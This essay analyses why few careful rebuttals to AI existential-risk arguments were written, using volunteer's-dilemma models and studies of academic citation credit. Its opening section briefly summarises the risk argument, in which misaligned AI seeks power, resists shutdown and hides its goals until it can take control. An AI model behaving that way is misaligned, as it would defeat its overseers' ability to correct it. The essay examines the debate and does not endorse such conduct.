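# Free-riding and the scarcity of careful rebuttals to AI risk arguments

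## What a careful rebuttal is, and the evidence that few were written

Since the 2000s a small number of writers have argued at length that advanced artificial intelligence could kill humanity or permanently take control from it. Philanthropists have given millions of dollars and many people have changed careers because of these AI risk arguments. Few of the experts who doubt the arguments have answered them in detail. Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew attention to this in an interview released in July 2020 by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. In their introduction to the interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) reported his view that "very few skeptical experts" had engaged fully with the case and written down, point by point, where they thought the mistakes were.

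Garfinkel had made the same point in his own words two years earlier, at a London conference for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In that talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) said there had been "very little substantive written criticism" of the arguments, although many people had expressed doubts or been dismissive. He supported more work on AI safety on both occasions, but it bothered him that so many careers depended on arguments that hardly anyone had tried to refute.

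The arguments run roughly as follows. Developers build AI systems that can plan and act better than people can. Nobody knows how to specify exactly what humans want, so some of these systems end up with goals that differ from ours. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a capable system has a reason to seek power and resist shutdown. If people notice too late, or the system outwits their attempts to correct it, they lose control permanently. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) includes a further step, in which an AI system improves itself so fast that it far surpasses human intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest statement of the arguments in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The usual example is a machine that is told to maximise paperclip production and turns the world's resources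 into paperclips.

### What counts as a careful rebuttal

A careful rebuttal is a reply that states the argument fairly, says which step fails and why, and answers the obvious responses. Garfinkel's interview is a decent example, whether or not he was right, because a reader can see exactly which claim to check. He spent the first 45 minutes on the case for taking AI seriously before raising his main objections. He then challenged the step in which a single system jumps far ahead of every other. He put the chance of such a jump below 10%, because AI had so far improved a few tasks at a time and he saw no good written argument that this would change. A defender of the risk arguments will answer that a system with bad goals would hide them until it was strong enough to win, so nobody would get a warning. Garfinkel replied that, with gradual progress and millions of systems at work, he expected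 some clumsy attempts at deception to fail visibly long before any one system could destroy the world.

Most replies have been of other kinds, such as dismissals, which give a verdict without a reason. Yampolskiy (2021) collected dozens of these in *AI Risk Skepticism*, including "technopanic" and "nerd Apocalypse". He is a computer scientist who thinks the risk is real and calls the firmer sceptics deniers, so we can't assume his collection is a fair sample of sceptical opinion. It also includes a more sober example from 2009, when a panel of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, reviewed earlier writing on machines that design ever more intelligent machines and reported "overall skepticism" about the prospect. In the passage Yampolskiy quotes, the panel doesn't identify a faulty step in the argument.

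Other critics object to talk of extinction without addressing whether AI could cause it. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a popular example, the Distraction Argument. Its premises are that such talk encourages investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and draws politicians' attention away from present systems and towards future ones. The conclusion is that the talk distracts from harms that AI is already causing. The Distraction Argument is reasonable to debate when the question is what governments should attend to this year, but it doesn't rebut the risk argument, because a system with the wrong goals could still take control even if all of these claims were true.

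A short objection engages with a step of the argument but doesn't follow it through. Garfinkel's example is the complaint that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be too clever to fill it with paperclips. Bostrom's book contains a long reply, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any goal. A critic might have a good answer to that thesis, but one who never mentions it has left out the hard part of the rebuttal. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, offered a better short objection, also in Yampolskiy's survey, that doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of ifs and the failure of any one would prevent the disaster. But that applies to every argument with many steps, and a reader still needs to know which step is weak and how weak it is.

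The standard is demanding, and someone can be right to reject an argument without meeting it, so a shortage of careful rebuttals doesn't mean there are few grounds for doubt. Garfinkel compared the risk arguments to Zeno's paradox, the ancient Greek argument that motion is impossible. Everyone could see that its conclusion was false, and it had only about three steps, yet by his account nobody could say clearly what was wrong with it until around 1900, when mathematicians had the necessary concepts. He also thought that the common reaction of "this seems off" deserved some weight, especially because people who knew machine learning well seemed to have it more often.

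### Never written, thin, or unread

A "missing" rebuttal can be one that nobody wrote, a thin one, or a good one that few people read. Garfinkel's remarks contain evidence of all three, and each needs a different explanation.

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel said that sceptical AI researchers "generally will not take the time" to go through the writing and explain why they disagree. In *AMA or discuss my 80k podcast episode*, an online question session after the interview, he credited a 2018 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with shifting many people's views against a sudden leap in AI abilities. He added that he saw no clear reason why someone could not have written it in the mid-2000s. That suggests a persuasive critique was possible for ten years or more before it was written. But the economist Robin Hanson had already argued in 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with the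 AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that AI would advance through growing computing power and many small improvements. Garfinkel thought those arguments had held up well.

Many replies to AI risk arguments were thin. A number of people published articles against *Superintelligence* when it came out, but Garfinkel complained that they often did not engage closely with the book. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) cites pieces from *Wired*, *Fortune* and *The Guardian*, and one from *The Verge* headlined "Google's AI head says super-intelligent AI scare stories are stupid". A newspaper column rarely has room to answer the obvious responses, though where a piece appeared proves little about its quality.

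Serious exchanges could also lack depth. Christiano had published a short account of how AI might go wrong, and Hanson read it as a version of the principal-agent problem in economics, in which, for example, a patient hires a doctor who knows more and may have different interests. Hanson objected that nothing in the economic research on this problem suggests that a cleverer agent makes matters worse. Christiano replied, and then the exchange fizzled out. Garfinkel thought that an argument given so much weight should not end with a ten-minute blog post and a five-minute criticism of it, and that somebody ought to read the economics properly. By the time 80,000 Hours released the interview, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson had written an essay on what that research implies about AI risk, which 80,000 Hours included in its list of further reading.

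Some rebuttals existed but found few readers. Besides Hanson, Garfinkel named Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, and Brian Tomasik, who had written a long post against Bostrom's case for a rapid takeoff. Both had made arguments similar to Garfinkel's, and he found it "a bit mysterious" that neither had received much attention. In the question session, Wei Dai, a longstanding contributor to the forum LessWrong, objected that people there had noticed many of the problems years before, and linked four of his own posts and comments as proof. Garfinkel answered that he had not meant to deny it. A shortage of volunteers cannot explain why such rebuttals were neglected, since volunteers had already written them.

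This evidence comes from one well-placed reader. Nobody in these exchanges counted anything, and Dai's objection shows how easily people can miss good work on a forum. The lack of rebuttals is also less striking given Garfinkel's second complaint, that there was not much to rebut. In 2018 he described the published case for catastrophic accidents as mostly *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, plus a handful of shorter pieces. Some arguments that safety researchers found more convincing existed only in conversation or in private documents, which outside critics couldn't see. Five years later Nielsen (2023), a scientist who takes the risk seriously, wrote in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that the arguments on both sides "aren't very good". Nielsen had at first blamed the people doing the work, but later attributed this to the difficulty of the problem.

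The 2020 observation is also out of date. Garfinkel recorded the interview about a year before its release, so he was describing the literature of roughly 2019. Many more replies have appeared since, including AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, though Swoboda and colleagues still found hardly any in scholarly publications in 2025. The scarcity that most needs explaining is therefore the one between 2014, when Bostrom published a book-length argument for critics to answer, and about 2020.

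### Why a rebuttal is a public good

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and its provider cannot easily exclude anyone. Free-riding means enjoying such a good while leaving others to provide it. Suppose a household on a dark street could put up a lamp at its gate. The light would serve everyone who walked past without being used up, and the household could not practically keep it from neighbours who paid nothing. Each neighbour wants a lit street but would prefer that someone else buy the lamp. The street may well stay dark, even if a lamp would be worth far more to the residents together than it costs.

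A careful rebuttal is a public good. One reader can learn from it where an argument breaks down without leaving any less for the next. Anyone can use a published rebuttal, because even when a journal charges for access, other people can repeat the point for free. A critique circulated in a private document is different because its author chooses who sees it.

The work of writing a careful rebuttal falls on the writer, and it has grown. Yampolskiy remarked in 2021 that it might no longer be possible to read everything on the subject. The interview gives some idea of the benefit. After working through the arguments, Garfinkel lowered his estimate of the chance of an existential accident by roughly a factor of ten. Howie Lempel, who interviewed him and only had to read the results, said he could not understand how he had missed some of the problems before. People choosing careers or making grants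 stood to benefit in the same way, whichever side they leaned towards.

A rebuttal differs from the usual free-rider case in that one determined person can write it alone. Garrett Cullity, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, describes the reasoning of someone who holds back: if others produce the good, I will have it anyway, and if they don't, my contribution won't be enough to produce it. The second half of this reasoning applies to an army or a clean river but not to a rebuttal. Someone able to write one can still be held back by the effort involved and the hope that somebody else will do the work.

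Cullity also distinguishes two outcomes. In one, some people contribute and others free-ride on their work. In the other, nobody contributes, so the good is never produced and nobody can free-ride on it, though there is still a free rider problem. Sceptics who point to Hanson's posts and write nothing themselves may be free-riding. Where no rebuttal exists, sceptics are at most waiting for each other to write one.

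People may also hold back without considering whether acting is worth the effort, because of diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less duty to act when others could act too.

Four explanations for the scarcity are worth comparing. The free-riding explanation is that doubters would welcome a careful rebuttal but leave the work of writing it to one another. The academic credit explanation is that publications, citations, jobs and standing go to other work, so a scholar who spends a year on a rebuttal falls behind. The motivation explanation is that people who believe in a grave danger will write about it for years, while those who think it imaginary would rather work on something else. The inability explanation is that critics have no adequate answer to give.

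## The view that experts leave the work to one another

Free-riding can explain the scarcity of careful rebuttals only if at least some doubters could write one. In his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson gave the general reason they might not. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, quote his conclusion that large groups do worse than small ones at providing the goods their members share. Olson made exceptions for very small groups and, in a passage quoted by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, for groups with coercion or "some other special device" to make members act in their common interest. AI researchers are a large group, and nobody can order them to write rebuttals.

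Free-riding can occur even when one person could write the rebuttal alone. Bergstrom and colleagues give the example of a driver who passes a broken traffic signal on a busy road and wonders whether to report it. One call is enough, but if every driver believes that somebody else will call, the signal stays broken.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose that N experts could each write the rebuttal. Every expert gains b if at least one of them writes, and anyone who writes loses c, which is smaller than b. They decide at the same time, without talking. An expert who was sure that everyone else would stay silent would write, because b − c is better than nothing, but one who was sure that somebody else would write would stay silent and gain all of b. Diekmann noted that the game differs from other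 social traps because neither choice is best regardless of what the others do.

The game has N simple solutions, in each of which one particular expert writes and the rest don't. But if the experts are all alike and can't confer, they have no way to settle on who it should be. The only solution that treats them all alike is one in which each stays silent with the same probability, q. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, finds it by comparing the two choices. Writing gives b − c for certain. Staying silent gives b unless all N − 1 others are silent too, which happens with probability q^(N−1), so silence is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. If writing were worth more, everyone would write, and then each would rather have left it to the others. If silence were worth more, nobody would write, and then each would rather have written. The two must therefore be equal:

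b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

This gives q^(N−1) = c/b, so each expert stays silent with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The probability that all N stay silent is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If the effort of writing a rebuttal is half of what the rebuttal is worth to its author, then c/b = 0.5. With two experts, each writes with probability 50%, and the chance that nobody writes is 25%. With ten, each writes with probability of about 7%, and the chance that nobody writes rises to about 46%. With a hundred, that chance is about 50%. The table gives the chance that nobody writes for this and two other values of c/b.

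| Number of experts | Cost is 10% of benefit | Cost is 50% of benefit | Cost is 90% of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 25% | 81% |
| 10 | 8% | 46% | 89% |
| 100 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The chance that nobody writes the rebuttal never exceeds c/b. Each expert is indifferent between writing and waiting only when the chance that all the *others* stay silent is exactly c/b. The chance that the whole group stays silent is slightly smaller, because that expert must stay silent too. A thousand experts are therefore hardly more likely to leave the rebuttal unwritten than ten are. Above about ten experts, the chance of silence depends almost entirely on how the burden of writing, c, compares with the benefit to one person, b. This ratio matters more in explaining the scarcity than the fact that thousands of people work on AI.

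The outcome is still bad. Writing and silence are equally good on average, so each expert can expect only b − c, the same as from writing the rebuttal. If the experts could agree on an author, that person would get b − c and everyone else would get the full b. An editor could help a little by collecting offers and choosing one author, so that two people never did the same work, but Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, showed that larger groups are more likely to produce no volunteer even then. These results assume perfectly rational players, but Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that larger groups were less likely to produce no volunteer in the laboratory.

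### When the cost exceeds any one expert's benefit

The argument so far assumes that c is smaller than b. Suppose instead that a careful rebuttal takes 200 hours to write and is worth 2 hours of time to each of 1,000 experts. Together they would gain the equivalent of 2,000 hours from 200 hours of work. But whoever wrote it would give up 200 hours and gain only 2, so nobody writes it, whatever they expect the others to do. Adding experts doesn't change this. With a million of them, the rebuttal would be worth 2 million hours in total, but its author would still gain only 2.

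The two situations are different failures and need different remedies, though both can be called free-riding. Where c is below b, an expert would write a rebuttal if they knew that nobody else would, so the experts just need a way to decide who will. Diekmann found that the game has a definite rational answer only when players can communicate freely. It might be enough for a workshop organiser to ask one expert by name.

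Where c is above b for everyone, asking experts to do the job achieves nothing, because each would refuse even if no one else could do it. Somebody has to raise the author's return or lower c. In the example, 12 minutes' pay from each of the 1,000 experts would cover the 200 hours, and each would get a benefit worth 2 hours' pay. But such a fund is also a public good, so each expert would prefer that the others paid into it.

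An outside funder could pay instead, but too small a payment can leave the experts in a volunteer's dilemma, each waiting for another to write. If the funder pays the author the equivalent of 199 hours, the author gives up only 1 hour for a benefit worth 2. But c/b is then 0.5, and the chance that nobody writes is still about 50%. A payment above 200 hours more than covers the work, so nobody has a reason to hold back.

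Olson argued that a good like this can appear without any funder if one member would gain more from it than its entire cost. That member will supply it alone, and the others will benefit for free. The rebuttal would get written, for example, if one of the 1,000 experts stood to gain the equivalent of 300 hours from it, or if the group included a company with a similar stake in avoiding regulation. This is less reliable with two or more such members, because each can leave the job to another. Diekmann (1993) lists this case as another instance of the volunteer's dilemma. If two members would each gain 300 hours from a rebuttal that takes 200 hours to write, the formula gives a 44% chance that neither writes it, whereas a single such member would certainly have written it.

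People also differ in what they get out of doing a good deed themselves. Bergstrom and colleagues sort them into three types. "Last-resort" types will act if nobody else does, as when c is below b. "No-not-me" types won't act even then, as when c is above b. "Let-me-do-it" types would rather act themselves than have someone else do it. In their experiment, all but one member of each group received a $10 bonus, and the others could give up a small sum to help the one who didn't. Among anonymous participants who were the only possible helper, 21% refused when helping cost $1, and 40% refused when it cost $4. The share of "let-me-do-it" types was 22% at $1 and 15% at $4.

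The game involved only a few dollars, so its percentages can't be applied to AI experts. The trend is still relevant, because as the cost of helping rises, more people become unwilling to help even when nobody else can, and a careful rebuttal takes a lot of work.

The eager volunteers are more of a problem for the free-riding explanation, because they don't care how many others could do the work, and one is enough. If one expert in a hundred were like this, a field of 500 would have a more than 99% chance of containing at least one. Bergstrom and colleagues explain Wikipedia this way. The English edition had about 30,000 active editors, fewer than one per thousand users, and they wrote articles that somebody else would probably have written anyway. A defender of the free-riding explanation can fairly reply that a Wikipedia edit may take ten minutes. The eager volunteer for a rebuttal has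 to doubt the risk arguments, know them well, and enjoy the work enough to spend several weeks on it. That combination might be rare, but it would have to be very rare for a large field to contain nobody who has it.

### Why short dismissals should outnumber careful rebuttals

In the volunteer's dilemma an expert either writes or doesn't, but actual critics also decide how much effort to make. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared public goods by how individual efforts combine. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the differences with a city's walls. The city may depend on a single wall whose strength is the sum of everyone's work, on a single wall that is only as good as its lowest point, or on the highest of several walls. The last is a best-shot good, whose value depends only on the best contribution.

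Rebuttals are close to best-shot goods. Their value to a reader depends mostly on the best one available, because ten poor refutations of the risk argument add little to an excellent one and can't replace it. Hirshleifer concluded that the usual undersupply of public goods gets worse under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on people taking turns to contribute, and their results agreed with it.

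A small model shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that a rebuttal of quality x is worth bx to each of N readers, including its author, and takes the author kx²/2 of effort, measured in the same units. The squared term means that each improvement takes more effort than the one before, which seems right, since it takes a minute to say that an argument looks wrong but weeks to answer its best defenders. One more unit of quality takes kx of effort and is worth b to the author, so an author who considers only his or her own benefit stops at x = b/k. That unit is worth Nb to the group, so the best stopping point for the group is Nb/k, which is N times as high.

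With b at 2 hours, k at 1 and only ten readers, the author stops at quality 2 after 2 hours of work, about the time a quick blog post takes. Quality 20 would be best for the ten readers together, and it takes 200 hours. With a hundred readers, the ideal rises to 20,000 hours, or roughly ten working years, so the assumption that hours rise with the square of quality isn't meant literally over such a range. But the author still stops after 2 hours, however large the audience. Varian found the same for the reliability of computer systems, where adding more identical people raises the ideal amount of effort but leaves the total unchanged.

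This version predicts short replies but few careful ones, which fits the record better than a prediction of total silence. The articles against *Superintelligence* and the brief exchange between Hanson and Christiano are both consistent with it.

Strictly, the model predicts only one short reply, because once it exists a second author gains nothing by matching it. Many short replies would appear only if authors wrote without knowing what the others were doing. Bergstrom and colleagues describe a model of this kind by Barbieri and Malueg, in which everyone chooses how much effort to make at the same time. Each person may do nothing or a little, and as the group grows, individual efforts and the benefit to everyone tend to shrink.

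The smooth cost curve also leaves out the work of getting started. A critic has to read a long book and a good deal of online argument before writing anything careful, whereas a dismissal requires none of that. With so much reading required first, critics would tend to write either two paragraphs or a great deal, with little in between. But thin replies are weak evidence for free-riding in particular, because newspaper columns are short whatever the writer's motives, and a critic who found the subject boring would also stop early.

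### Waiting each other out

Both models treat the decision as a one-time choice, but experts had about six years after *Superintelligence* to notice that few people had answered it in detail and to reconsider. If they had played the volunteer's dilemma anew each year, with a 50% chance of silence each time, the chance of silence in all six years would have been under 2%. That calculation is too simple, since an expert may hold back one year because somebody else might write the next.

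*Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) models this kind of waiting. Everyone values the public good equally, but supplying it would be a different burden for each person, and nobody knows how large anyone else's burden would be. Waiting is unpleasant because nobody enjoys the good in the meantime. *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) summarises the result: people with larger burdens plan to wait longer, so the person with the smallest burden gives in first and supplies the good, but only after a delay.

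Bilodeau and Slivinski then asked what happens if everyone has limited time and knows how much effort the work would take each person and how much each would gain from it. Imagine that one expert would find a rebuttal worth writing at any time up to 2030, and all the others only up to 2027. After 2027 the first expert is the only candidate left, and so will write. The others know this, so shortly before 2027 they would rather wait a little longer than do the work themselves. That makes the first expert the only candidate at that point too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier point, back to the present, so the first expert writes immediately. Other things being equal, the volunteer is the person who gains the most relative to the effort, is the most impatient, or has the longest time left to enjoy the result. In a university department, this means that professors close to retirement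 are less likely to become chair.

Differences between people make silence much less likely. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, give theoretical predictions for a case where acting costs 25 and the benefit is 50. If all members are equal, somebody acts 75% of the time in a pair and 58% of the time in a group of five. If acting still costs one member 25 but costs the others 35, that member is predicted to act every time in both group sizes.

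The AI case partly fits this pattern. Christiano and Garfinkel, who wrote or spoke at length against parts of the classic arguments, both already worked in or close to AI safety. They had done the reading, so a critique took them less effort than it would have taken an outsider. Garfinkel's remark that someone could have written Christiano's 2018 post in the mid-2000s would also fit a long wait for someone who could write it with little enough effort.

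But waiting games are a poor explanation of a long scarcity. People in these games give in because waiting hurts, and someone who thinks the risk arguments are wrong and mostly harmless loses very little from another year without a rebuttal. A growing field should also have shortened the wait. *The Good Samaritan and Traffic on the Road to Jericho* (Bergstrom, 2017) studies travellers who pass a person in trouble one after another. When stopping is harder for some travellers than for others, more traffic brings help sooner, because someone who finds it easy comes along earlier. In Bilodeau and Slivinski's model, one simple way for silence to last forever is that the burden of acting, c, is at least as large as the benefit, b, for everyone. If experts left the arguments alone for years while the field grew, that looks more like c above b than like willing authors waiting for each other.

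Experts might also avoid the arguments so as not to discover that they would be good at answering them, but this probably explains little about AI experts. *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance* (Morath, 2011) models two people who can find out beforehand how hard a task would be for them, and who can each see whether the other has done so. Not knowing can be better if a deadline is near, after which one of them gets the task at random, but finding out is always better if the deadline is distant. Rebuttals have no deadline, and nobody assigns them at random.

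### Believing that someone has already answered

Experts may also stay silent because they wrongly think a good rebuttal exists. This mistake can do more damage than the calculated waiting described above.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a probability r that the rebuttal already exists. A new one is then useful only with probability 1 − r, so writing it makes sense only if c is less than (1 − r)b. When c is half of b, an expert who thinks the rebuttal probably exists won't write one, even if certain that nobody else is about to. If every expert believes this and they are all wrong, none of them will write, although any one of them would have done so had they known that no rebuttal existed. A weaker belief also makes silence more likely. With r at 0.4 and c still half of b, the maximum chance that nobody writes rises from 50% to 83%.

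Someone who hears respected colleagues call the risk arguments silly may reasonably, but mistakenly, suppose that one of them has worked through the details. The AAAI panel's 2009 report of "overall skepticism" could have left the same impression. Checking is slow because the existing replies are spread across blogs, forums and private documents. Someone could also make the opposite mistake and write a new critique because they have never come across Hanson's or Tomasik's.

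A mistaken belief that an answer already exists would be the easiest failure to fix. Somebody would only have to announce that the answer is missing, or keep a public list of which steps in the argument critics have addressed. Garfinkel made such an announcement in 2018 and again in the interview released in 2020, and many more replies have appeared since. Correcting some experts' mistaken belief could explain those replies, but AI also became far more capable and prominent in those years, which gave people other reasons to write. Nothing Garfinkel reported shows how many experts held the belief, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

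### Where the assumptions fit AI experts badly

The least realistic assumption is probably that the people who could write the rebuttal are also the people who need it. All the drivers want the traffic signal repaired, but an expert who can say exactly where the risk argument fails learns little by writing it down. The readers who gain most are those who can't judge the argument alone, such as a student choosing a career or a foundation making grants. The expert benefits indirectly, perhaps through better policy or fewer questions from journalists. So b is small for the people whose c is lowest, which makes it more likely that no expert would write the rebuttal even if nobody else could.

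The view also wrongly assumes that experts choose at the same time, without knowing what the others are doing. Experts meet at conferences, can see what others have published, and could ask who is working on a reply. Diekmann's game has a clear answer when players can communicate freely, so if the doubters all wanted a rebuttal and each had enough to gain from it, they should have been able to arrange one.

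But one volunteer may not be enough. The risk arguments come in several versions, and a reply to the claim that one system will suddenly jump ahead doesn't address the versions that assume gradual progress. Readers may also want to hear from more than one critic before they change their minds. Bergstrom and colleagues cite work by Leo on a volunteer's dilemma that requires several volunteers, in which larger groups are again more likely to have too few. Needing several volunteers would make the free-riding explanation stronger than it is in the basic game.

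Experts may also care who writes the rebuttal. Bilodeau and Slivinski found that such preferences don't affect who volunteers, as long as everyone would rather leave the job to anyone else than do it themselves. A sceptic who fears that a clumsy rebuttal would embarrass the sceptical side doesn't meet that condition, and has a reason to write the rebuttal before someone else does.

Finally, c and b are fixed in these models, and only the eager volunteers get anything from writing beyond a share of the common benefit. For a working academic, much of c is the other papers he or she could have written in those 200 hours, and much of the possible gain depends on how a hiring committee would judge the result.

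## The view that academic careers do not reward rebuttals

The academic credit explanation doesn't depend on experts waiting for one another. An expert who knew that nobody else would write the rebuttal could still decide that writing it would set back their career too much, because journals, funders and hiring committees reward almost any other work more.

### What researchers get credit for

Researchers mostly give their findings away in the hope of recognition, which later brings jobs, grants and promotion. Most of that recognition goes to whoever publishes a new result first. Few committees have time to read every candidate's work closely, so they also look at how many papers a person has published, in which journals, and how often other researchers cite them.

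A refutation does poorly by these measures even when it is right. It takes its subject from someone else's work, so it seldom looks new, and if it succeeds, people may lose interest in that subject. In *Ten Simple Rules for Writing a Reply Paper*, the biologist Simmons (2015) warned that few people will cite a reply that only refutes its target, "because the case is closed". Simmons added that nobody can get a grant for writing replies, and that critics make enemies who may later review their papers and grant applications.

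One solution is to make the criticism part of a new contribution. Simmons gives the example of biologists who spent months of computer time searching for the best evolutionary tree for 500 kinds of organism. Another biologist, Nixon, invented a method that found better trees in under two hours on a desktop computer. In 2014 Nixon's paper received 86 citations and the original received none. An expert who doubts that one AI system could suddenly leap ahead has the same incentive to publish a new model of AI progress instead of rebutting *Superintelligence* step by step. The model might be valuable, but readers would have to work out which parts of the risk argument still held.

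*Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) examines comments in the *American Economic Review*, which are short articles that challenge a paper the journal has already published. In the 1980s more than 10% of the journal's papers were comments, but the share has since fallen to 2–3%. All the editors since 1985 said the journal had not explicitly changed its policy. One of them, Orley Ashenfelter, believed that comments don't earn the same "points" as other publications in tenure decisions. Another, Robert Moffitt, suspected that many people would rather write a new paper that criticises the old one, openly or by implication.

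Other editors had different explanations. Ben Bernanke wondered whether authors now expand their comments into full papers, though Ankel-Peters and colleagues looked for such papers in leading journals and found few. Pinelopi Goldberg suggested that published research has become more rigorous and leaves fewer questions open. The decline therefore doesn't by itself show that comments earn too little credit, but two former editors of a leading journal thought that credit was part of the reason.

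### How often other researchers cite rebuttals

The best-known evidence comes from fisheries science. Jeannette Banobi and colleagues at the University of Washington studied seven prominent papers from *Nature* and *Science* that other scientists had rebutted. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), the seven papers had 2,982 citations, about 426 each, while their 24 rebuttals had 323, about 13 each. The originals received about 17 times as many citations per year as the rebuttals.

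The rebuttals also did little to change opinion. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, only 5% of the citations to the originals were critical, and the originals remained as popular as before. Rebuttals did somewhat better in less prestigious journals, where they averaged 7.2 pages, compared with 1.7 in the more prestigious ones. This might be because readers value a fuller argument, or just because specialists read specialist journals.

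Seven papers is a tiny sample, and failing to cite a rebuttal doesn't always mean neglecting it. One of the disputed papers projected that all marine fisheries would collapse by 2048. Branch (2013), in *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper*, examined 664 papers that cited this paper and found that only 11% referred to the projection. The rest had little reason to mention a rebuttal of it.

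Ankel-Peters and colleagues found a similar gap in economics. Between 2010 and 2020 the *American Economic Review* published 56 comments on 53 papers. After a comment appeared, the criticised paper received an average of 74 citations a year, and the comment received seven. The pattern held even for comments that raised serious problems. The best-informed economists were not much more attentive. In the *Review* and two other journals of the same association, only 41 of 205 citations of a criticised paper were accompanied by a citation of the comment.

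Ankel-Peters and colleagues judged by eye whether a comment reduced its target's citations, and saw no drop. *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2021) used a more formal method. It compared 204 economics studies that other researchers had tried to replicate, 111 of them unsuccessfully, with studies that had similar citation histories but no replication. It found no evidence that a failed replication reduced a study's citations. Researchers evidently respond much more when a journal retracts a paper. Earlier research that Coupé and Reed describe found that retracted papers in biomedicine lost about 65% of their yearly citations.

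*The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study. It covers more than 3,000 critical letters published in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and the *Physical Review* journals, and compares each criticised paper with a similar one from the same journal. The letters had no clear effect on a paper's later citations or on its authors' careers, measured by their publications and citations. In the first years after a letter appeared in *Nature*, *Science* or *PNAS*, only about 10% of the papers that cited the criticised paper also cited the letter. The share was about 15% for the *Physical Review* journals, and both shares fell with time.

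Chen, Murray and colleagues think that most researchers never see the letters. Most of the letters contained substantial work, such as new data or a partial replication, so poor quality is an unlikely explanation. The researchers who did cite a letter tended to work on topics close to the original paper's, where they were more likely to come across it.

These studies probably exaggerate what a critic loses, because they compare rebuttals with the papers they criticize. A comment with seven citations a year looks neglected next to a paper with 74, but what a young economist loses by writing it depends on how many citations his or her alternative paper would have received, and many academics would be happy with seven. None of the studies compares rebuttals with those alternatives, so they show that rebuttals get much less attention than their targets, but not that writing one harms a career.

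Citations are also a poor guide to whether a rebuttal helped anyone. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* examines citations of three articles that criticised the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people behave differently because they know that researchers are studying them. Among papers that cited the critiques, those that accepted the effect outnumbered those that rejected it by between 6 and 34 to one. Of 197 citations of one critique by papers that accepted the effect, 189 presented it as support for the effect. A committee that only counted citations would still have been impressed. But a reader who was persuaded would probably have dropped the subject and cited nobody, so an author may get less credit for a rebuttal the more it helps readers.

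Writing about a discredited idea might even harm a scientist's career. In the late 1960s some chemists believed they had found a new form of water, called polywater, which turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. The blog Overcoming Bias reported a study by the economist Arthur Diamond, which found that scientists who wrote about polywater, whether for or against it, later received fewer citations than those who hadn't. Diamond valued the loss at roughly $13,000 to $19,000 over a lifetime. The blogger wasn't entirely convinced that criticising polywater did any damage, and scientists who join a controversy may differ from their colleagues in other ways. But an AI researcher who considers the risk arguments silly might well prefer not to be associated with them, even as a critic.

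### Word limits, deadlines and fees

Critics who don't mind the lack of credit still need somewhere to publish. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, checked the rules of 330 leading journals, 15 in each of 22 fields. Only 207 accepted critiques of papers they had published. Among journals that stated limits, the median limits were 1,000 words and 12 weeks after the original paper came out. The *New England Journal of Medicine* allowed letters of up to 175 words, and *The Lancet* gave critics two weeks to submit.

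Formal criticism is rare even in journals that allow it. Hardwicke and colleagues randomly sampled 2,066 articles from journals that accepted critiques and found that only 39 (1.9%) had received one. Most published claims, right or wrong, never get a formal reply. By that standard, the lack of replies to AI risk arguments is ordinary, although few published claims have led so many people to change careers.

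Replying can also be expensive. In *Scientific journals should not charge to publish response articles*, Barnas (2025) described answering a paper that had serious implications for conservation policy in Canada's boreal forest. The journal offered to publish the response for free behind a paywall, but anyone could read the original without paying. Barnas's team paid more than $4,000 to reach the same readers. Barnas wrote that the response "did very little for my career" and took time away from other research.

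No careful rebuttal of a long AI risk argument would fit into 1,000 words. But these rules explain little about the years before 2020, because they apply to critiques of journal articles. *Superintelligence* was a book, and Yudkowsky's essays were online. A critic could have answered them in an ordinary article, or in a blog post of any length at no charge, though a blog post would hardly have counted toward an academic career.

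### Offering economists credit for helping Wikipedia

If a lack of credit holds experts back, offering them credit should bring more contributions. *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods* (Chen, Farzan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Wikipedia, where corrections are also a public good and the experts who make them usually get no credit.

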